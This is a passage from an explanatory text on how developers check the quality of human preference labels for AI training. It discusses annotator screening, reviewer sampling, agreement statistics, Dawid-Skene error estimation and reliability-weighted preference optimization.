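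The rewrite helped less with the rankings. In the larger version of the dataset, where several people labeled each answer, annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.4% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.9% on which was more harmless. This may be because the researchers broke only the safety question into parts. For ranking two safe answers, the guidelines still listed several virtues, including objective evidence, neutrality, balance and low legal risk, in no order of importance. The researchers told annotators to use their best judgment when the choice was hard.

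Developers can also write a separate criterion for each comparison. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test of reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for each pair of responses, then each student judged by each criterion which response was better or whether the two were tied. The team threw out 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students could not agree.

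For the two emails to the landlord, "Which is better?" would be too vague because it doesn't specify whether anger or civility counts as better. "Which mentions thirty days?" would be too specific because anyone could answer it by searching the text, and the answer wouldn't indicate quality. "Which is more likely to persuade the landlord to pay?" is specific enough to apply but still requires judgment.

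Checking the criterion first is sensible, because disagreement over a vague criterion is weak evidence about the responses. Even among samples whose criteria had passed, about a fifth were discarded because annotators disagreed. The two checks removed 38% of the original samples, 23% over the criteria and 15% over disagreement. Discarding the disputed samples also makes the test easier than real use, where close cases remain. Jin and colleagues describe their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 as substantial agreement, though by Krippendorff's own standard it supports only tentative conclusions. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, so the figure can't show whether other people would have understood the wording.

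Clear instructions can bias a dataset without lowering agreement. BeaverTails' rule on contested subjects is defensible, but once annotators have learned that neutral answers are safe, their agreement is not evidence that users want neutrality. Examples can have a subtler effect. To encourage variety, Anthropic sent its select workers a list of things to try, such as having the model rewrite pasted text in another style or asking it why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. Because only about 30 people received the list, a few suggestions could shape a noticeable share of the prompts, and someone checking those prompts for sophistication would probably approve them. A developer could measure the effect by giving different examples to two randomly chosen halves of its workforce and comparing the resulting prompts and labels.

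### Asking annotators for reasons

A label shows which response someone chose but not why. A written reason helps most when there is no correct answer to check the label against. This was normally the case in Community Alignment, because Meta told annotators, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." After that instruction, it would have been hard to justify removing people for unusual preferences, so the researchers checked whether annotators were paying attention and could explain their choices.

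Every annotator began with ten multi-turn training tasks. About 9% of training tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. If the user wanted an essay for a high school science project, for instance, the other responses might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The project removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. It also grouped annotators by country and language, 500 to a group, and a group could not start production until it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

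These thresholds were fairly lenient. With attention tests making up 9% of tasks, an annotator who completed ten tasks would see about one test on average, so many careless people would never have had the chance to fail two. Someone who clicks at random among four responses passes a quarter of the time. If everyone else always passes, a group of 500 can include 100 random clickers (20%) and still have an 85% pass rate.

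The project also checked annotators' written reasons for their choices. During their training, annotators had to give a reason at every turn of the conversation. Auditors from Meta and the data supplier then rated the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A group could move on only if at least 85% were rated medium or high. In production, the project asked for reasons on 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have written them with AI. It removed more than 350 annotators for failing several checks.

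Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this method affected whose preferences they collected. Annotators labeled responses in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi as well as English, but had to write their reasons in English so that the supplier could audit them everywhere. The supplier also screened annotators for some knowledge of English. The dataset may therefore misrepresent people who don't speak English and regions where it isn't spoken, which is a serious problem for a project meant to capture a wide range of views. Using auditors who read the local languages would have reduced this problem.

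### Checking reasons with a language model

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so some developers now have a language model review them first. For the *PrivacyAlign* dataset, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people compare pairs of messages drafted by AI agents, which act for a user by sending messages or using other software. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message and explained why.

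In one case, a user asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One draft contains only the list, while the other adds medical notes about malnourished children and a nursing mother. The annotator marks the second draft as a leak, names the medical details, and prefers the first because it completes the task without exposing them. The choice, marks and explanation are consistent, and a reader can find every detail the annotator cites in the drafts.

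The software rejected explanations under 12 words and required at least six words about each leak or omission. It warned annotators who preferred the only message they had marked as leaking, or who spent less than 90 seconds on an item, but they could dismiss the warnings. After annotators submitted their answers, the software showed them an AI-written list of the information in each message and let them revise their answers. This can catch honest oversights, but it also helps someone who skimmed the messages write a detailed explanation.

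A language model then audited every explanation on four points:

- **Quality.** It scored the explanation from 1 to 5. A 1 is too generic to check, and a 4 or 5 compares specific content from both messages.
- **Preference.** It inferred which message the explanation favored and compared that with the annotator's choice.
- **Contradictions.** It looked for statements that conflicted with the marks for leaks and omissions.
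- **Grounding.** It checked whether each factual claim in the explanation appeared in the story or the message that the annotator attributed it to.

The audit prompt told the model not to decide which message was better. When the model flagged many of an annotator's explanations, the researchers read them and, if they confirmed that the work was poor, deleted everything that person had submitted. This human review protects annotators from mistaken flags, but it doesn't catch poor explanations that the model failed to flag. Each annotator judged only six items, so two or three flags could reflect either carelessness or bad luck.

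Annotators agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. They agreed on omissions 75.8% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.120. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in 16.5% of messages. At that rate, annotators would agree about 72% of the time by chance. The researchers report that the majority's verdict on omissions matched their own reference labels better than such a low kappa would suggest.

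The task design probably contributed too. Annotators saw the two messages but not the files and stored facts that the agent had consulted, so they could usually spot an omission only if the other message included the missing detail. Auditing their reasons could not have fixed this, because an annotator who lacks the information needed to judge can still give an explanation that is specific, consistent and accurate about everything on the screen.

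### A worked audit of one record

The invented record below returns to the emails about the deposit, with an instruction, a rating of strength and a reason added.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My landlord has kept my deposit. Write him an angry email." |
| Instruction | "Choose the more helpful response. Check specific claims." |
| Response A | Calls the landlord a thief and says the law gives him thirty days to repay |
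| Response B | Firm and civil, with no mention of the law |
| Label | B is much better |
| Reason | "B stays polite and correctly tells him he has thirty days to pay. A is just insults." |

The auditor starts with the prompt, because changing it may make the rest of the record obsolete. A real user might send this request, and a search finds no near-copies by the same annotator. But the prompt doesn't say where the tenant lives or when the tenancy ended, so nobody can check the thirty-day deadline. The auditor asks for a version with both details, which means the model must write new responses and the annotator must compare them. The existing record can still be useful as a comparison of tone, provided the developer settles what the instruction means.

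The instruction is ambiguous. The user asked for an angry email, and "more helpful" could mean matching that tone or getting the money back. A careful annotator could choose A on the first reading and B on the second, so the auditor can't treat either label as a mistake. The guideline writers add a rule that annotators should favor the tone the user asks for, but rank a response with personal insults below one without. Under that rule, B ranks higher. Every earlier comparison that raised the same question now needs to be reviewed.

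The auditor then reads the label and the reason together. Both favor B. The reason mentions specific content and discusses both responses, so it would probably score well for quality. However, it fails the grounding check because it credits B with a deadline that appears only in A. The word "correctly" is also unsupported, because the annotator could not have verified the deadline without knowing where the tenant lives.

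The annotator may have confused the two responses or skimmed them. Either way, they rated B "much better" partly for a merit that belongs to the rejected response. The auditor returns the record without saying which answer is expected, and asks the annotator to apply the new rule and quote the sentence about the deadline. The annotator may well choose B again, perhaps by a smaller margin. The auditor also reads several of the annotator's other explanations to see whether this was an isolated mistake. Comparing labels would not have revealed it, because seventy of the hundred annotators in the original example also chose B.

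## How developers use reviewers to check annotators

The audit of the landlord record took several careful readings, and the record then went back to the annotator. A developer with hundreds of thousands of records can't check each one that closely. Many developers instead rely on meta-annotators, who review other annotators' work and approve, correct or reject it. Some read every item and decide whether it may enter the dataset. Others check a sample from a batch and accept or reject the whole batch. Meta-annotators may also settle disagreements between annotators, or coach them by returning work with comments. One person can do all of these jobs, but they cost different amounts and catch different mistakes.

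### Reading every item

For Llama 2, Meta had a team of content managers read the annotations and approve the ones it would use for training. An annotation had to be consistent with the conversation so far, follow the instructions in the prompt, and contain no writing errors or prohibited content, such as help with crimes. Reviewers could fix small faults and approve the text themselves. They rejected annotations that needed major changes and explained how to improve them.

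These criteria suit responses that annotators write for a model to imitate, but they don't test whether an annotator picked the better of two responses. A reviewer can correct a misspelled word without changing what the annotator meant, but can correct a choice only by reversing it, which replaces the annotator's judgment with the reviewer's.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of ratings for single responses, about 200 annotators took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The supplier, Scale AI, ran automated checks during annotation. Each response had only one annotator, but at least two people reviewed every annotation.

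Reviewing every item works best when the reviewer can see the mistake in the text. In *HelpSteer3*, a later NVIDIA project (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on responses and another group edited the responses to follow it. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they personally preferred. The project had these tasks redone, which left 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones added 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. A reviewer can spot edits that ignore the feedback by comparing the response, the feedback and the edit, without having to share the editor's taste.

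### Accepting a batch on a sample

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper arrangement, used to collect labels on the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses. The company that employed the annotators had chosen 70 of them from about 200 candidates. When an annotator finished a batch, the company's quality team reviewed it against the researchers' standards. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection. The quality team also collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers, sometimes daily.

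The company benefits when its batches are accepted, so the researchers' sample is the only independent check. The reliability of this check depends on how many items the researchers read. The binomial formula from the qualification tests also applies here, but true agreement now means the share of the whole batch on which the researchers would agree with the annotator.

The table gives the chance of acceptance for three sample sizes. It assumes that each check takes three minutes and that the batch is much larger than the sample.

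| Items checked | Matches needed | Time | True agreement 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1 hour | 21% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 5 hours | 0.6% | 10% | 58% | 99% |
| 400 | 360 | 20 hours | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 54% | over 99% |

When reviewers check 100 items against a 90% agreement standard, a batch with 85% true agreement still passes about one time in ten. Checking 400 items reduces that to about one time in 500, but takes 15 more hours per batch. A batch that exactly meets the standard fails nearly half the time at either sample size, so a supplier that wants its work accepted reliably has to aim well above 90%.

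Setting the sample size as a minimum percentage of the batch works poorly because precision depends mainly on the number of items checked. Ten percent of a 4,000-item batch is 400 items, which is plenty, but ten percent of a 200-item batch is only 20, and a batch with 85% accuracy would then pass about 40% of the time. A developer could apply the same standard to every batch by fixing the number of items instead.

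Rejecting a batch improves the data only if somebody then goes through the labels outside the sample. Suppose a batch of 1,000 labels has 150 that the researchers would dispute, and they find 15 of them in a sample of 100. If the company corrects only those 15, the other 135 remain. If it sends the batch back unchanged and the researchers draw a new sample each time, the batch has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts.

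The 90% mark is also surprisingly high for preference labels. If two annotators each agree with a researcher on 90% of the same comparisons, they must agree with each other on at least 80%. But the annotators of BeaverTails, the related dataset from Peking University, agreed that often only on whether an answer was safe, and far less often on which answer was more helpful. Perhaps the researchers on Safe RLHF were mostly checking safety labels. They may also have looked at the annotator's choice first and asked only whether it was acceptable, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching a choice the researcher made independently.

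### Settling disagreements

Reviewers can save time by focusing on items that annotators disagree about. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three annotators rate the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. If the ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The researchers also clarified their guidelines on difficult cases, had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of annotators who seemed untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with others.

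Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Finally, the researchers dropped responses whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. By then the project had discarded about half of its annotations.

This increase can't show how much the reviewing improved anyone's judgment, because keeping the ratings that agree most automatically raises agreement. In the extreme case, five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three must pick the same response, so if the developer keeps the three labels that agree most, those three always match. A five-point scale and fewer extra raters weaken the effect but don't remove it. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which collected three to five labels per comparison,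 kept the three that agreed most and excluded comparisons where those three still differed widely.

The performance of a reward model trained on the data is better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 and on the original HelpSteer. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better response, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% and the one trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%, although HelpSteer2 is the smaller dataset. The quality control probably helped, but HelpSteer2 also had more varied prompts and responses from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality control.

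### Coaching with scores

Coaching aims to improve an annotator's future work as well as the item under review. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe how it works on Meta's internal labeling platform. Researchers write the guidelines and a scoring scheme. Auditors, who are experienced annotators with extra training and higher pay, apply the scheme to other people's work. Under one version, the auditor grades an annotation on several criteria, and the software combines the grades:

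score = Σ weight × (grade / highest possible grade)

In one example, helpfulness and truthfulness each count for 30% of the score and harmlessness counts for 40%. Grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5, in that order, give a score of 70%. If the score is below the project's threshold, the software marks the annotation "REDO", keeps it out of the training data and returns it to the annotator with the feedback.

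This is more useful to an annotator than a bare rejection, because it shows which criterion caused the problem. But the weighted total can hide a serious fault. With the same weights, a response graded 5 for helpfulness, 1 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness gets 76%, so it scores higher than the first example despite being less truthful. When accuracy matters, a project needs a minimum grade for truthfulness as well as a minimum total.

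### Language models as assistants and reviewers

The MILO studies also tested whether language models could speed up annotation and reviewing. The results are mainly of historical interest because the studies used 2024 models, which current ones far surpass, and none of the tasks was preference annotation. But the results are still a rare measurement of how professional annotators respond to a model's suggestions.

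In one experiment, 46 annotators classified comments on social media posts, for instance by whether a comment was relevant or civil. Half of them saw a model's confidence in each answer, with the likely answers already selected. They finished 12% faster, saving about three seconds per job. Measured against auditors' earlier labels, accuracy was 96.5% with help and 96.3% without. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but working faster didn't obviously reduce overall accuracy.

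Annotators took longer when they disagreed with the model, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that professionals assess suggestions critically. Difficult comments could also explain the pattern, since they would take longer and produce more disagreement even if nobody thought hard about the suggestion. The averages don't show a decline in one of the rarer categories. Among the comments that annotators marked as informative or insightful, the share that auditors had also marked fell from 62.5% to 40% when annotators had the model's help.

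In a second experiment, twenty annotators wrote answers to questions about images. Ten could ask a model for a draft, and the other ten worked alone. The assisted group took 23.4% longer, partly because they had to read and check long drafts, and their answers were 39% longer. Auditors who compared the answers without knowing which group wrote them found the assisted ones slightly more helpful overall and about equally honest.

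The results varied greatly with the type of question. When annotators had to interpret a scene, auditors judged the unassisted answer more honest 46.7% of the time and the assisted one only 13.3% of the time. The gap is large, though there were only 40 such questions. The researchers had told annotators not to paste in the model's text, but found that they had still copied its invented details into their own answers.

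In the third experiment, a model acted as the reviewer and graded 397 written answers on four criteria. Seventeen researchers then said whether they agreed, and they accepted all four grades 79.55% of the time. This rate overstates the model's value, because both the model and the researchers gave most answers the top grade. A program that gave every answer the top grade would also have had a high agreement rate, but it would have caught no bad work. The researchers also saw the model's grades before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Many complained that the model was too harsh, yet their own grades were slightly lower than the model's on average.

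*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that tools can help, this time with preference labels. Its annotators verified comparisons from existing public datasets, so they were in effect reviewing choices made by other people and models. The protocol requires them to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run code to see whether it works. They may also consult other language models but may not rely on them entirely, and they remain responsible for the final choice.

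The researchers compared three versions of the task by training a reward model on each version's results and averaging that model's scores over several tests. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model-written description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
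| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each version used a different set of comparisons. Before the experiment, models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The jump of 2.1 points from the second version to the third is harder to attribute to chance. The same people worked on all three versions, so practice could explain part of the jump if they used the full protocol last. In a separate comparison, having language models check the labels without human guidance added only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues mention that their checking models may have been too weak, and newer ones might well do better.

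NVIDIA was stricter for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, encouraging annotators to check facts with a search engine but banning language models. The ban keeps the labels independent of any model's preferences, which matters if the purpose is to learn what people prefer. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the ban may make labels somewhat less accurate for factual or technical comparisons. A developer could let annotators use models to check code and claims but not to ask which response is better, though this would be difficult to enforce.

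When a model does the reviewing, someone has to check its work. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three data science professionals examine language models' criticisms of AI agents that were handling customer requests or writing code. For each step that a model flagged as a mistake, the professionals recorded whether it was one and whether the model's explanation was right. A senior annotator periodically reviewed their decisions. On a shared set of 15 cases, the agreement among the three, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, just below Krippendorff's threshold for reliable data.

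About 88% of the steps flagged by the best model contained a real mistake, but only about 65% also had a correct explanation. An annotator coached with these comments would often be told the wrong reason for a real mistake. The professionals didn't look for mistakes that the models had missed, because that would have meant evaluating every step from scratch. The study therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes the models missed, a limitation it shares with PrivacyAlign's audit.

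### When reviewers share the annotators' mistakes

Reviewers usually learn from the same guidelines as the annotators, and often from the same trainers, so they may repeat the annotators' mistakes instead of catching them. Suppose a batch of labels contains 100 careless errors and 50 errors from a rule that annotators and reviewers both misread. A reviewer who catches 80% of the careless errors leaves 20 of them and all 50 misreadings. A second reviewer who catches 80% of those 20 leaves 4 careless errors and the same 50 misreadings.

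The two reviewers reduced the number of errors from 150 to 54. The first removed 80 and the second only 16, at the same cost. The share of errors that were misreadings, which don't cancel out in training, rose from a third to 93%. After one round of review, developers would probably gain more from paying for a reviewer with different training, or for tests of the guidelines, than for another round of the same kind.

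Discarding unusual labels carries a similar risk. Suppose four of five annotators rate the first email to the landlord highly because the thirty-day deadline sounds precise, while the fifth looks up the law and finds that the deadline is wrong. Keeping the three ratings that agree most would discard the only well-informed one. Wang and colleagues defend this kind of filtering in *HelpSteer3*, reporting that the outliers they inspected in early feedback tended to be mistaken. That's a good reason to remove outliers by default, but on technical questions it would be safer to have an expert read the dissenting annotator's reason first.

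The other part of the objection is that annotators will learn to guess what the reviewer wants. They have a motive, because they can be removed from a project for consistently disagreeing, but there is little direct evidence that they do this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers some indirect evidence, reporting that annotators from Scale AI tended to choose "better" or "much better", while those from another supplier, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments.

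Another explanation they offer is that Translated's annotators had easier prompts, on which responses differed less. This seems more likely, because Scale AI also supplied HelpSteer2's annotators, whose preferences cluster near a tie.

 

Dai and colleagues recognized the danger when they set their acceptance rule. They write that complete agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive for the supplier, and that "aiming for absolute agreement risks introducing additional biases from the research team". Some disagreements are careless mistakes, but others are close cases where a thoughtful annotator differs from a researcher. Annotators can avoid disagreeing in close cases only by adopting the researcher's taste. Requiring 90% agreement leaves some room for such differences, but if more than a tenth of the comparisons are close, it still pushes annotators to adopt that taste. That pressure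 is acceptable under Coyne's extension model, in which annotators are supposed to apply the designers' standard, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what other people think.

The pressure would ease if reviewers made their own choice before seeing the annotator's, and rejected a label only when they could name the rule it breaks. A developer could also test directly for guessing by giving one random sample of labels to the usual reviewers and another to a reviewer who knows the guidelines but has never discussed cases with the annotators. If the annotators agree much less often with the outside reviewer, they have probably learned the usual reviewers' habits along with the rules. With 400 labels in each sample and agreement around 85%, a gap of more than about five percentage points would be unlikely to be chance.

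## What theory says about wrong labels and unreliable annotators

Any reviewer will miss some wrong labels. A developer who can't find them can still work out how they affect training. The effect depends less on how many there are than on whether they mostly err in the same direction.

### Random flips shrink the scores

Suppose a share P of careful readers prefer one response to another. Slips and inattention then reverse a share e of the labels, regardless of what the responses say. The dataset shows the preference at a different rate:

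observed P = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P)

The first term counts readers who preferred the response and recorded that preference correctly. The second counts readers who preferred the other response but clicked this one by mistake. With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap the reward model learns falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05.

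The formula can also be written as

observed P − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (P − 1/2)

Random flips therefore move every preference toward an even split, but they don't reverse any preference while the flip rate e is below one half. With enough labels, the reward model still learns the right order, but settling a close comparison takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without flips, or 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2.

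| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward gap most when the preference is clear. With 20% of labels flipped, no learned gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the reward model underestimates how bad a terrible response is. The gaps implied by the labels also no longer add up. If 90% of readers prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the true gap between A and C is 4.39. After the flips, the labels comparing A with C imply a gap of 1.34, while the labels for the two smaller steps imply gaps that total 2.09. No single set of scores fits all three comparisons, so training produces a compromise between them.

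A developer who knew e could recover P as (observed P − e) / (1 − 2e). For the 90% preference, that is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. But the result is sensitive to errors in e. Assuming e = 0.1 gives 0.80, and assuming 0.25 gives 0.98. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. That range is too wide to use for this correction, and it includes honest disagreement as well as mistakes.

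### Errors that lean one way reverse the order

In the example of the two emails to the landlord, suppose that 70 of 100 careful readers would choose the civil one. The insulting email mentions a thirty-day deadline, which sounds precise. If that detail sways 40% of those 70 readers and nobody switches in the other direction, the civil email gets only 42% of the labels, and the learned gap goes from 0.85 in its favor to 0.32 against it.

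In this example 28% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been random, the civil email would still have led with 59% of the labels. Collecting more labels makes things worse, because it increases the developer's confidence in the wrong answer. With 100 labels, the civil email has about a 4% chance of winning a majority by luck, and with 10,000 it has practically none.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, make the same point about checking a model's predicted probabilities against labels that contain errors. They write that with a fixed number of annotators, adding more examples generally doesn't remove the bias, and taking a majority vote may not remove it either. They give each annotator two error rates, one for each true answer. Random flips are the special case where the two rates are equal. In the email example, the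 rates are 40% and zero.

### From agreement to accuracy

Developers rarely observe error rates, but they can observe how often annotators agree. If two annotators are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for the accuracy above one half gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

By this calculation, WebGPT's 73% agreement implies an accuracy of about 84%, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators implies about 75%. Labels can therefore be fairly good even when agreement looks poor, but only if several assumptions hold.

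The assumption of equal accuracy is the least important of them. Two annotators would also agree 73% of the time if one were right 95% of the time and the other 76%. Their average accuracy would still be about 85%, but one can't tell from the agreement rate which annotator is better.

Correlated errors do more damage. Suppose a misleading cue, such as a confident false claim, leads both annotators to the wrong choice on a fifth of the comparisons. On the rest, each is right 78.5% of the time, independently. They still agree 73% of the time, and the formula still gives an accuracy of 84%, but their true accuracy is 63%. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter describe the extreme case, in which two annotators who are always wrong on a two-way choice agree perfectly.

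The formula is also valid only if a right answer exists. If 70% of people firmly want civility and 30% firmly want anger, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. The formula converts this into an accuracy of 70% by counting the minority as mistaken, even though everyone reported their preference correctly.

### Estimating error rates and answers together

With a third annotator, a developer can estimate each person's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same few thousand comparisons. Ana and Ben agree on 74%, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%.

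Define a person's skill as 2p − 1, which is 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for perfection. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then for any two people

2 × agreement − 1 = skill of one × skill of the other

The three products are 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.12 for Ben and Cleo. Ana's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

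With only two annotators, there is one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies. Hanada and Futami confirm that one or two annotators are generally too few, while three informative ones are enough under suitable assumptions. Two can suffice if the developer can also sort the items into groups in which the true answers occur at different rates. Agreement rates alone don't determine whether annotators are better or worse than chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement as 90%, 80% and 60%. The usual solution is to assume that they are better.

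Now suppose Ana prefers response A, Ben and Cleo prefer B, and neither response is more likely in advance to be better. The chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if B is. A is therefore better with probability 0.072 / 0.120, or 60%, despite losing the vote. Across all comparisons, the majority is right 87.6% of the time and Ana alone is right 90% of the time, so using Ana's labels alone improves accuracy only slightly. It may be more useful to learn that Cleo's labels add almost nothing.

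Real datasets have missing labels and lopsided errors, so they need a more general procedure. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised one for patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable. It starts from a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the current answers.
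2. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.

In the example, scoring the annotators against the majority vote first gives estimated accuracies of 88% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. The estimates for Ben and Cleo are too high because their own labels help form the majority. Repeating the steps moves the estimates toward 90%, 80% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, warn that it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

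The method keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can use labels from biased annotators. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response 95% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. Their choice of the longer response is weak evidence that it is better, with odds of 0.95 to 0.70 (about 1.4 to one), but their choice of the shorter response is strong evidence that the shorter one is better, with odds of 0.30 to 0.05 (six to one).

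But if most annotators share a bias, the method treats the bias as correct and lowers the estimated accuracy of anyone without it, such as the one person who looked up the thirty-day deadline. It does the same to annotators with minority values. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, imagine annotators from two warring countries judging who is winning. If most of the annotators come from one country, a filter that removes outliers will remove the other country's view.

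Researchers have proposed testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves. They give a language model ten of a person's labels on offensive comments, have it predict the rest, and drop people whose labels it predicts badly. This keeps people who consistently hold a minority view, but also people who consistently make the same mistake. A model predicted each political group's views more accurately after this filtering than after filtering based on agreement between annotators. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the filter also removed the people who were hardest to predict from the test data.

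Passonneau and Carpenter used the Dawid–Skene method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 annotators per item, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. Preference datasets seldom have that many annotators per item, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label.

### Judging users without gold questions

Overlap is even rarer when the annotators are ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but they have little reason to choose carefully, and the company can't insert gold questions because users write their own prompts.

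Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with different models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should favor the stronger model, while people who click at random will split evenly. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response in a share m of comparisons, then a user with attentiveness a picks it with probability

1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

This is the flip formula with a in place of 1 − 2e. An annotator who clicks at random on 40% of comparisons reverses half of those labels, so e is 0.2 and a is 0.6.

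When m is 0.74, as in one of Cai and Li's experiments, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it in about 27. A cut-off at 33 would misclassify roughly 7% of each group. If the models are equally good, both kinds of user pick each model about 25 times, so the method cannot tell the users apart.

A user's clicks depend on both their attentiveness and the difference between the models, and the two can't be separated from the clicks alone. A fully attentive user with m = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with m = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that m is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it from a few dozen comparisons. The doubtful part is assuming that m is the same for everyone. A careful user who mostly asks for poems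 may prefer the weaker model's poems, and the filter would classify that user as careless.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who labeled 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and careless ones were random. In one simulation, 80% of the users were almost fully attentive and the rest had an attentiveness of 0.2. The researchers trained a model by direct preference optimization on all the labels, then on only the labels from the 80% of users ranked most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model from 63% to 67% with one set of prompts, and from 67% to 73% with another.

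The filter kept exactly the share of users who were attentive, a share no real developer would know. In a second simulation, where attentiveness varied continuously, the gains were six points and one point. The experiments show that the algorithm recovers attentiveness when users behave according to the formula, but whether real users do so has not been tested.

### Putting reliability into training

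Instead of removing people, a developer can give their labels less influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. It runs a version of Dawid–Skene with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and drops the comparisons that come out as ties. It then weights each remaining comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

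weight = (1 + tanh(1 − H)) / 2

H is the entropy of the vote after adjusting for reliability. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. For five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so the split comparison still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

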